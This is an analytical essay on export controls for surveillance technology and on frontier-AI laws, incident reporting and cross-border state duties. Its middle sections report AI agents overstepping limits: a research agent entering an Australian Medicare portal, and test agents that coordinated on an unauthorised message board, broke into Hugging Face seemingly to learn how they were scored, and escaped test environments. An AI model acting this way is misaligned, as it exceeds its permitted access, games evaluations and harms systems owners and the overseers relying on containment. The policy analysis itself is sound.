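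The Regulation is under review, and the Commission ran a public consultation on it from July to 15 October 2026. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission said that changes may be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on businesses. Human Rights Watch wants the review to lead to stronger checks on buyers and to reports that link each technology to its destination. Similar proposals have failed before. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), eight governments, including Poland and Sweden, opposed tighter controls in 2019, largely for economic reasons.

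### American human rights controls

The United States has connected export licences to human rights since the 1970s. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send "crime control" items, such as handcuffs, polygraphs and fingerprint equipment, to most countries other than close allies. Officials consider whether the buyer might use them to violate human rights. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended licences to export crime control equipment to China.

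In October 2020 the department told its officials to weigh human rights in nearly all licence applications, including those for items it controls for other reasons. Officials could now refuse a licence for a powerful computer because the customer runs a censorship system. But they can weigh these risks only when an export needs a licence, and most face recognition software can be exported without one. In July 2024 the department proposed requiring licences for face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. It had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office in January 2025. The law firm Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* describes the EU's catch-all as one of the few areas where Europe controls exports that the United States does not.

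The US Commerce Department can also restrict exports to a particular company by putting it on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send the company an item covered by US export rules then needs a licence, and officials often review applications with a presumption of denial. In October 2019 the department listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. They included police bodies in Xinjiang, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. In 2021 the department listed NSO Group for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against journalists and activists. In 2023 it confirmed that protecting human rights anywhere in the world is a ground for listing.

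The Entity List restricts what these companies can buy from America but does not restrict their sales. Hikvision may still supply cameras to a police force in Africa, though it may find it harder to obtain American chips for them. Listing can also change a company's behaviour. The department listed Sandvine, a Canadian network company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its technology for surveillance and censorship. It removed Sandvine in October, after the company agreed to withdraw from dozens of non-democratic countries.

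The protection that export controls give Uyghurs depends on American foreign policy. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered many subsidiaries. In November it suspended the change for a year under a trade truce that the United States and China negotiated without Uyghur participation.

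### Controls that protect the exporting state

Most of the recent American controls on AI serve the safety and power of the United States. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its stated aim is to stop those companies from using American technology to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests. The rule does not apply to computing for commercial recommendation systems because they do not pose the same threat.

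In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic shut down access to both models. Masnick (2026) compares the controls to treating AI models like weapons.

Officials applying chip controls consider whether a sale could strengthen a rival, while those applying human rights controls consider what the buyer will do to people. Rwanda does not threaten Poland, so only human rights controls give Polish officials a reason to block the sale of an interception system to Rwanda. Chip controls would apply even to a Chinese company that wanted to train a model for diagnosing cancer.

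A control adopted for security reasons can still protect human rights. A shortage of chips might slow a company that builds face recognition for the Chinese police, which would help some people in Xinjiang. But they would lose that benefit if Washington decided that the chips no longer mattered to its security. Meanwhile, buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips under the November rule because officials fear that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they file certain reports, so a Malaysian university needs a licence that an American company in Malaysia can avoid.

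### Who sells face recognition to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on international deals for face recognition and other AI between 2008 and 2021. They counted about 200 face recognition deals by Chinese exporters and about 130 by American ones. They then compared buyers by political system, and compared Chinese face recognition exports with American AI exports and with exports of other advanced Chinese technologies.

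Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import face recognition from China. This pattern did not appear in their imports of American AI or other advanced Chinese technology, so general trade ties with China are unlikely to explain it. These governments were also more likely to buy Chinese face recognition in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their political institutions.

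The timing suggests that some governments buy the technology to control protest, but it does not show that the cameras caused the decline. A government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and weaken the courts for the same reason. The count also gives a small pilot the same weight as a national system. *AI-tocracy*, an earlier study by the same economists, provides better evidence of the technology's effect. Using records of unrest and police purchases within China, it found that local police bought more face recognition after unrest, and that these purchases then reduced later unrest.

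American companies have sold to repressive police forces too. In 2025 the Associated Press, using leaked documents and emails, reported that companies including IBM, Dell and Cisco had supplied technology to Chinese police and surveillance firms over more than two decades. The companies generally said they had followed export rules. They may well have, because databases and servers rarely count as crime control equipment. This suggests that the rules miss the general-purpose technology that modern surveillance depends on.

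### Will buyers go elsewhere?

A common objection to refusing licences is that the buyer will turn to another supplier, so the exporter loses money and the people under surveillance gain nothing. The evidence on Chinese exports makes this plausible for face recognition. The objection is less convincing for interception systems. Companies still filed 233 applications in a year to sell European ones abroad, so apparently many buyers do not regard Chinese products as perfect substitutes.

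Refusing an export licence can protect people even when another supplier is likely to step in. Suppose a ministry would use a system against 1,000 people a year for five years, and that after a refusal there is an 80 percent chance that another supplier installs an equivalent six months later. If that happens, the refusal spares 500 people. If no one replaces the system, it spares all 5,000. On average, the refusal spares 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,400 people. These numbers are invented, but the objection that another supplier will step in holds completely only if replacement is certain and immediate.

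Spyware needs constant updates because phone makers keep fixing the flaws it exploits, so a government that loses its best supplier may soon have a tool that no longer works, and the replacement may be worse. This makes continued service a good target for export controls. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence to send listed software abroad, but its separate controls on technical assistance cover weapons and military uses, not repression. An engineer from Sofia who flies to Baku to repair an interception system may therefore need no licence for the repair.

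Defenders of exports can answer that a European supplier keeps some influence over its customer and could withdraw support after an abuse, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit, while another supplier might not. This argument is fair for companies that monitor their customers but weak for sales like those from Bulgaria, where the public learned of the licences only years later, through a records request and a leak.

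Some people would refuse the sale even if the buyer then went to another supplier. They think a state should not help to imprison a journalist just because someone else is willing to. This can justify a refusal, but the journalist is no safer if another supplier makes the sale. A government that cares about the outcome therefore also has to persuade other suppliers to refuse.

EU member states must tell one another when they refuse an export licence. Before granting a licence, an authority must check whether another member state has refused one for an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that state. The authority may still grant the licence, but must explain why.

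The main international arrangement is Wassenaar, under which 42 governments agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. They added equipment for intercepting mobile phones in 2012, and spyware tools and internet surveillance systems in 2013. Members commit to controlling the listed items through their own laws and sharing some information about sales and refusals. The arrangement is not legally binding, and it leaves licensing decisions to each government without requiring any to refuse a sale on human rights grounds. China is not a member, but Russia is and can block changes to the lists, which need every member's agreement.

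Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with spyware and other commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed its code of practice, which calls for better oversight of their own use of such tools and for export controls that take account of human rights. The code is voluntary, so a government that supports it can still license spyware for Azerbaijan without breaking any legal obligation under it. The code does not cover face recognition cameras.

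## Frontier models: whose harm is counted and who is told

An export licence lets an official stop a sale, but AI can also harm people when nobody has sold anything. In an earlier example, a land registry in Montevideo found that a model under test at a Californian company had entered its server. Similarly, in June 2026, an OpenAI research agent (a model that works through a task by itself, often over many steps) entered an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI took about twelve weeks to tell the government.

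Laws on frontier models determine which harms developers must guard against and whom they must tell when something goes wrong. The laws of the EU, California and New York count harm to people abroad more often than one might expect, but none clearly requires a developer to warn a foreign government.

### Where the victims have to be

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", according to the text of Article 55 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act's definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers risks with "a significant impact on the Union market", either because a model reaches many users or because it could damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

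If a criminal group could use a model to wipe the patient records of every clinic in Peru, that danger would be a systemic risk, on a strict reading of the Act, only if the damage would carry over into the European market. In practice this limit excludes less than it seems to, because a model that can do this in Peru can also do it in Europe, and the developer has to assess what the model can do. The limit matters more for harm tied to one place. If a model's safeguards fail in Quechua but work in every European language, the developer could argue that the Act doesn't require it to look for that weakness.

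The Act's definition of a "serious incident", which a developer must report, is much less tied to Europe. It covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Only the last category depends on EU law. One death is enough, and the wording does not require the victim to be in Europe. A developer could therefore have to report the attack on Peru's clinics even if it fell outside the risks that the developer must assess in advance. A developer could object that the definition concerns failures of AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds the makers of models.

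California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk." Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was voluntary, so the law mainly adds the requirement to follow them.

The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

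- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not limit where the victims are, so on the text 51 deaths in Lima count as much as 51 in Los Angeles. The legislature's findings mention benefits for Californians, and California's courts presume that a state law does not operate outside the state unless lawmakers clearly intended it to. But SB 53 regulates the developer's own precautions and reports, so counting deaths in Lima does not impose Californian law on anyone in Peru.

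Other parts of the definition matter more to people abroad. If criminals persuade a model to write attack code and then use it against a clinic themselves, the incident probably does not qualify, whether the clinic is in Peru or Fresno, because a person is directing the cyberattack. The financial threshold also favours rich places. If a hypothetical attack destroys $3 million of equipment at each hospital, it crosses the $1 billion line after 334 hospitals. Where each hospital has only $300,000 of equipment to lose, it takes 3,334.

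SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a frontier model helped the US military choose targets and the operation was lawful, the deaths of people abroad would not count, however many there were. The exclusion covers harm to Americans too, but military operations mostly endanger foreigners.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by 1 January.

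The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and also does not limit where the victims are. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would cover a company that trained a model in Manhattan and offered it only in South America. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

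### Who must be told, and how fast

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers may follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports based on the kind of harm. The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
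| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

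A developer that follows the EU code must name the victims or the affected group in its first report, if it knows them. The Commission could therefore learn within days that an attack had hit Peru's health ministry, but the code requires neither the developer nor the Commission to tell the ministry.

Both American laws set a shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must disclose these within 24 hours to an "appropriate" authority, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If the people in danger were patients in Lima, the appropriate authority might well be Peruvian. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring notice to a foreign government. But neither law mentions foreign authorities, and a developer could argue that a call to the FBI was enough.

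California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and must consider the need to coordinate. An official could reasonably read "entities" to include the Peruvian health ministry, though lawmakers were probably thinking of state and federal bodies.

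California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public will see little of them. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027 and New York from 2028. From these totals, the health ministry in Lima may learn that cyberattacks are becoming more common, but it would not learn that one of them had targeted Peru.

Confidentiality does not have to prevent sharing. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing with foreign governments would require more trust. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed on a similar channel for AI incidents. China can offer warnings in return because it has leading developers of its own, which Peru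 lacks.

### The Medicare portal

The agent had a research task on medical spending when it entered the portal, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Albanese gave the date as 18 June. In Canberra it was already early on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament in November.

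OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it eight days after that, and Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September.

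The agent retrieved some non-public data. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the government said that no personal information had been accessed. Deputy Prime Minister Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. Hollingworth reported in *Breached!* (2026) that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

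No law seems to have required OpenAI to send that email. California's SB 53 counts harm only when somebody is hurt, when property losses pass $1 billion, or when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nothing published about the Medicare portal meets any of these conditions. New York's law had not taken effect, and Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models. The main federal statute on computer crime punishes unauthorised access but does not require the intruder to report it.

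Australian law was not much help either. Its data breach reporting rules cover personal information and bind the organisation that holds it. Its critical infrastructure rules bind the infrastructure's owners and operators. An Australian agency cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The government now plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

Even if the deadlines in the table had applied, they would not have solved Canberra's problem, because the reports would have gone to American or European offices with no duty to tell Australia. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August under California's.

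The emails show delays on both sides. OpenAI waited at least four weeks after recording the incident, and the warning then took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese objected to the channel as well as the delay. A public inbox is the normal place for a stranger to report a flaw, and OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence. But OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had done on a government's computers, which was a good reason to telephone someone senior.

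Albanese announced an inquiry into whether anyone had committed a crime and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. A prosecution would be difficult because Australia's computer offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and Marles stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in. By November, according to a later Information Age article, Albanese was describing the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

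OpenAI has apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further breaches, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A week before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI had introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. By mid-October it had published 19 such cases, Fortune reported. None of these laws required that much disclosure, but OpenAI can change its framework without asking the Australian government.

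Even a minor breach can justify an international rule, because the affected government may not know that it is minor. The breach of the statistics website was minor compared with a hospital shutdown, but the Australian government did not know that until OpenAI briefed it on 22 September, because only OpenAI had the record of what the agent had done. The government learned of the intrusion twelve weeks late and could not check during that time whether it was harmless.

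### Hugging Face and the testing exemption

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers around the world share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

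The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Schwab and colleagues note that in July the UK AI Security Institute and two developers all published accounts of agents acting against real systems or people during tests. The institute, part of the British government, recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is in the name of California's public, and Australians are not part of it. But if a court ordered OpenAI to contain its test agents better, Australia's Medicare portal would also be safer, because agents confined to their test environment cannot enter computers in any country.

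The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies may answer that the EU AI Act does not cover testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, this exclusion and the research exemption in Article 2 together mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The developer of a model that has never been on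 the market would then have no obligation to the Commission for what the model did during a test.

The Commission could reply in several ways. Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and developers could hardly assess risks from development if the Act ignored everything before release. The code of practice requires developers to track incidents over a model's whole life, and it treats versions of a model together, including those with few or no safeguards. Many test agents run on a less restricted version of a model the company already sells, and a research agent without the usual safeguards may well do so too.

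The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a company can count as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The argument that a model has been placed on the market is weaker for a test that took place entirely in California, because a system counts as put into service only if this happens in the Union.

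The wording better supports the Commission if the agent ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, and the companies if it ran on an entirely new one. This distinction makes little sense from the victim's side. The Australian officials who had to close their portal were no better off if the model that entered it was unreleased. An unreleased model may be more dangerous, since companies often test models before they finish adding safeguards.

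If the Commission wins, people outside Europe will benefit in the same indirect way as from California's suit. The Act requires developers to control systemic risks at Union level, so the Commission would probably have to argue that uncontained agents threaten Europe, which it could do without mentioning Australia.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

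Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record. So the US government knew first, and most other governments had to rely on public statements, although their banks and ministries use much of the same cryptography.

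The companies had good reasons to start with a single government. No company can quickly work out which office in each of nearly 200 countries is the right one to receive such a warning, and Services Australia's inbox shows what can happen when a warning goes to the wrong office. The US government runs many of the networks at risk, sets standards that much of the world follows and can brief its allies through secure channels.

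Secrecy is the stronger reason to limit who is told. If, for illustration, each government had a 2 percent chance of leaking the method, independently of the others, the risk of a leak would be about 45 percent after telling 30 governments and about 98 percent after telling 190. Some governments would also use the method. A leak would expose everyone, including the people in Peru whom a wider warning was meant to protect.

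The objection is that the US government is not a neutral recipient. The NSA protects American networks and also intercepts foreign communications, so it could use a weakness that other countries have not yet repaired. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. An engineer in Amman whose emails interest the NSA has reason to worry about who learned of a flaw first, even if nobody in Washington has misused the information.

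Security researchers usually warn whoever can repair a flaw before telling the public. This practice supports telling the bodies that maintain the affected algorithms and the large companies that build them into products, wherever they are, but it does not by itself justify telling one government before others.

The argument for secrecy also applies more to the attack method than to the advice. A bank in São Paulo can start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works. It only needs to know that it should hurry, and perhaps which systems to replace first. The NSA gave American networks that advice in public, so banks in Brazil could read it the same day. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped defenders everywhere set priorities, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

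Judging by what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, withholding the method was justified. Giving the US government a long lead on the practical advice would be much harder to defend, and the public record does not show how long that lead was. A few days would matter little, but if it was months, officials in other countries lost time they could have spent protecting their citizens.

### Protection without a vote

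People abroad get some protection from California's law without paying for it. When a developer tests a model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons, the test covers every country where the developer sells the model. The frameworks and safety summaries that SB 53 requires are on public websites, where an official in Lima can read them as easily as one in Sacramento. SB 53 also lets any "member of the public" report an incident, with no residency requirement, so the land registry in Montevideo could report one to California's emergency office.

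The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may help in a similar way. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor who finds that a company's test agents can reach the open internet would be helping Australians too.

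These benefits are real where Americans and foreigners face the same danger, as they would in a pandemic, but weaker where their interests diverge. A breach of an Australian website does not harm Californians, and SB 53 does not count it. When the US government wants to know about a weakness in foreign networks before others do, the interests of its officials may directly oppose those of foreigners. Reporting a danger to California's emergency office does not warn anyone in Peru.

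These rules therefore protect people other than home voters, but home voters and their officials have most of the power to enforce or change them. New York's law expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, so only state officials can enforce it. In California, the attorney general brings the cases. Unlike New Yorkers, Australians cannot vote out a New York attorney general who neglects the job.

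People abroad could also lose whatever protection they get from the state laws or the accord for reasons that have nothing to do with them, such as a court striking down SB 53 or the president losing interest in the accord. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT warns that California's and New York's could be prime targets. The accord is even more fragile because it is voluntary, and the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

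A defender of home rules can fairly answer that foreign governments should write their own. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Leicht, who thinks that states without frontier developers can do little to constrain how companies develop models and should instead govern how people use them. That is sensible advice for chatbots in schools or software in banks, but it would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because the agent that entered the portal was one OpenAI was running for its own research, not a product in use in Australia.

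Australia could still require any developer that sells there to report promptly when its systems enter Australian computers, even if the system involved is not for sale. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to comply. Its chief executive discussed the breach with Albanese by telephone, and the company briefed officials within two weeks of its email. Uruguay could pass the same law, but a developer might take it less seriously because it would have fewer customers to lose there.

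## State duties and lawsuits over harm to people abroad

Uruguay may struggle to make a Californian developer obey Uruguayan law. But international law may already require the United States to take care to prevent developers on its territory from seriously damaging other countries. The land registry in Montevideo could also try to sue the developer.

### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. The United States and Canada agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal, which awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938 and ordered emission controls at the smelter in 1941. The tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence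 of injury is clear and convincing.

Lawyers have since generalised this into a duty to take reasonable care to prevent cross-border harm. A government that took every sensible precaution has not broken that duty if a factory explodes anyway.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under the articles, a state must require prior permission for any activity that could cause significant harm abroad, and must assess the risk before granting it. If the assessment finds a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply. The governments then consult about precautions and look for a fair balance of interests. If they cannot agree, the state may still allow the activity, but it must take the other countries'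 interests into account.

If the United States followed these steps before a developer trained a dangerous model, Peru's interests would count and Peru would have a small say, but no veto. The procedure would be slow because leading companies often release several models a year, and a model that can harm Peru can probably harm nearly every other country too.

The articles also require a state to warn others of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means available. Australia would have benefited from a similar rule for developers when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare portal. But the articles apply only to governments, and a government can pass on a warning only if its own law makes developers report to it. Another article bars states from discriminating by nationality, residence or place of injury when they give victims access to their courts. The General Assembly has commended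 the articles to governments, but they have not become a treaty.

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The judges unanimously held that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Applying the duty was harder here than in the smelter case because every country's emissions mix in the atmosphere and private companies release many of them. The court held that a state can break the duty by failing to regulate companies, and that it is possible in principle to determine a single state's responsibility even when many have contributed. A state that wants compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its loss. The opinion isn't binding but carries great authority.

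### Would the duty cover AI?

A frontier model meets some of the requirements easily. A developer in California is on American territory, and the commission's definition of risk includes a small chance of disastrous harm. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people would fit that definition, although the accident would probably not happen in any given century.

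It is less clear that the articles would cover this kind of harm. The commission limited them to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", mainly to exclude the effects of economic policy. If a model's attack switched off ventilators in Lima, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the resulting deaths were physical consequences, even though the attack arrived as data. That argument would be much harder to make for a biased credit score or for surveillance. The harm must also be significant, which might exclude a break-in that changed no records in Montevideo.

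Uruguay would also have to show that the US government knew or should have known about the risk and did less than a careful government would have done. Laws such as California's SB 53 make knowledge easier to prove because they provide officials with reports of dangerous incidents. A government that avoided asking developers about risks could not easily defend itself by claiming ignorance, since assessing the risk is part of the duty.

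Causation depends on who acted. The smelter damaged the farms directly, but if a criminal group uses a model to attack clinics, the United States can argue that the criminals caused the damage. That defence is weaker when an agent breaks into a server during a developer's own test.

Some scholars think existing law covers such cases. Coco and Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), argue that a patchwork of existing duties, including the duty to prevent cross-border harm, applies to harm done through computers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), derive an obligation to regulate AI from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Their argument concerns human extinction, so it would not apply to a break-in at a land registry.

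Other lawyers and governments are more cautious. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law and cyber operations, says that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for operations that seriously harm another state. But it does not accept a general duty to take preventive measures against attacks that nobody has yet planned. In 2021 the British government said that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

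The case for extending the duty to AI accidents is good in principle, because only the home state can regulate what happens on its territory, whether at a smelter or a data centre. But states have not clearly accepted this extension as part of customary law.

Enforcement is also weak. The registry could not bring the claim itself, because states owe the duty to each other. Uruguay's government would have to bring it, and might not want a dispute with a large trading partner. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, do not accept the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. Uruguay would therefore normally need American consent to a hearing, as the United States needed Canada's in the smelter case.

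### Human rights and control over the source of harm

Human rights treaties give claims to individuals as well as states. But a state usually owes the rights in these treaties only to people within its jurisdiction, and courts disagree about whether people it harms across a border are within its jurisdiction.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broad view of jurisdiction in a 2017 advisory opinion. Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean. The court held that when activity in one state causes environmental damage that violates the rights of people in another, those people are within the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began, because that state has effective control over the activity and can prevent the harm. There must also be a causal link between the activity and the violation.

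If the judges extended this reasoning to software, patients in Lima could have a claim against Brazil for failing to control a Brazilian developer. They would have no such claim against the United States, which signed the American Convention on Human Rights but never ratified it.

The European Court of Human Rights refused to go this far in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had complained that emissions from Portugal and 32 other states were exposing them to heatwaves and wildfires. The court accepted that states control emissions from their territory and that these emissions affect people elsewhere. But it held that the applicants were within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone. It also rejected the claim against Portugal because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first.

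The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that if control over the source of harm were enough to establish jurisdiction, states could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world and could not foresee to whom. On the same day, it ruled for an association of older Swiss women that had complained about Switzerland's climate policy. Under these rulings, people in Zurich but not Lisbon can challenge Swiss emissions before the court.

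The worry about unlimited duties is strong for climate change, because every state emits greenhouse gases and everyone is affected. It is weaker for a break-in by an AI agent when there is one developer, one victim and a record of what the agent did. Judges could accept jurisdiction over such cases without letting everyone sue everyone. But the worry would be strong again after a worldwide accident, because one state might then face claims from billions of people.

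*Wieder and Guarnieri* does not fill this gap, because the interception in that case happened in Britain. When a school in Almaty scans its pupils with French cameras, the intrusion happens in Kazakhstan, so a pupil's claim against France would probably fail under *Duarte Agostinho* unless the manufacturer also processed the images in France.

### Why the Yemeni complainants lost

Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the German state must respect fundamental rights when it spies on foreigners abroad. In 2025 the court considered what Germany owes foreigners when another state harms them with help from within Germany.

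In August 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family. Relatives sued Germany over the US air base at Ramstein, arguing that a satellite station there played a key role in relaying the data that controls armed drones over Yemen (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen*, 2025). In 2019 a higher administrative court told the government to do more to ensure that the United States used the base lawfully, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020.

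The Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint on 15 July 2025, but it accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect human rights and the core rules of the laws of war even abroad. This mandate can become a concrete duty towards particular foreigners if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) notes that the court had never before recognised that such a duty could arise in a wholly foreign setting where the danger came from another state.

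The relatives lost because they could not show the danger of systematic violation. The German broadcaster DW reported that the court could not find that the United States used unjustifiable criteria to distinguish military targets from civilians. The court therefore left open whether Germany was responsible for the operations at Ramstein, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*.

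This standard is hard for a victim to meet. The relatives knew about one strike, but they had to prove something about American practice as a whole, and the United States keeps much of the evidence secret. Verfassungsblog criticises the judges for not checking the government's reading of international law more closely. The relatives' lawyer, Andreas Schüller, was more hopeful. Table.Media's *Ramstein proceedings* (2025) quotes him as saying that courts can now review such violations, "even if the court sets high hurdles for this".

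### A surveillance export and a frontier model

Suppose Germany licenses a company to sell an interception system to Jordan, and a Jordanian agency uses it to read the engineer's emails. The connection to German authority is arguably closer than at Ramstein, where Germany let an ally use a base, because a German official approved this sale. If the company instead sold face recognition software that needs no licence, the engineer could argue only that Germany failed to forbid the sale, which is a weaker connection.

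The engineer would also need evidence that the agency systematically breaks international law. Reports that it regularly tortures people it finds through intercepted messages might be enough, but proof that it had read one person's emails would not be. The Yemeni case was about the right to life, and the court might not protect privacy abroad in the same way.

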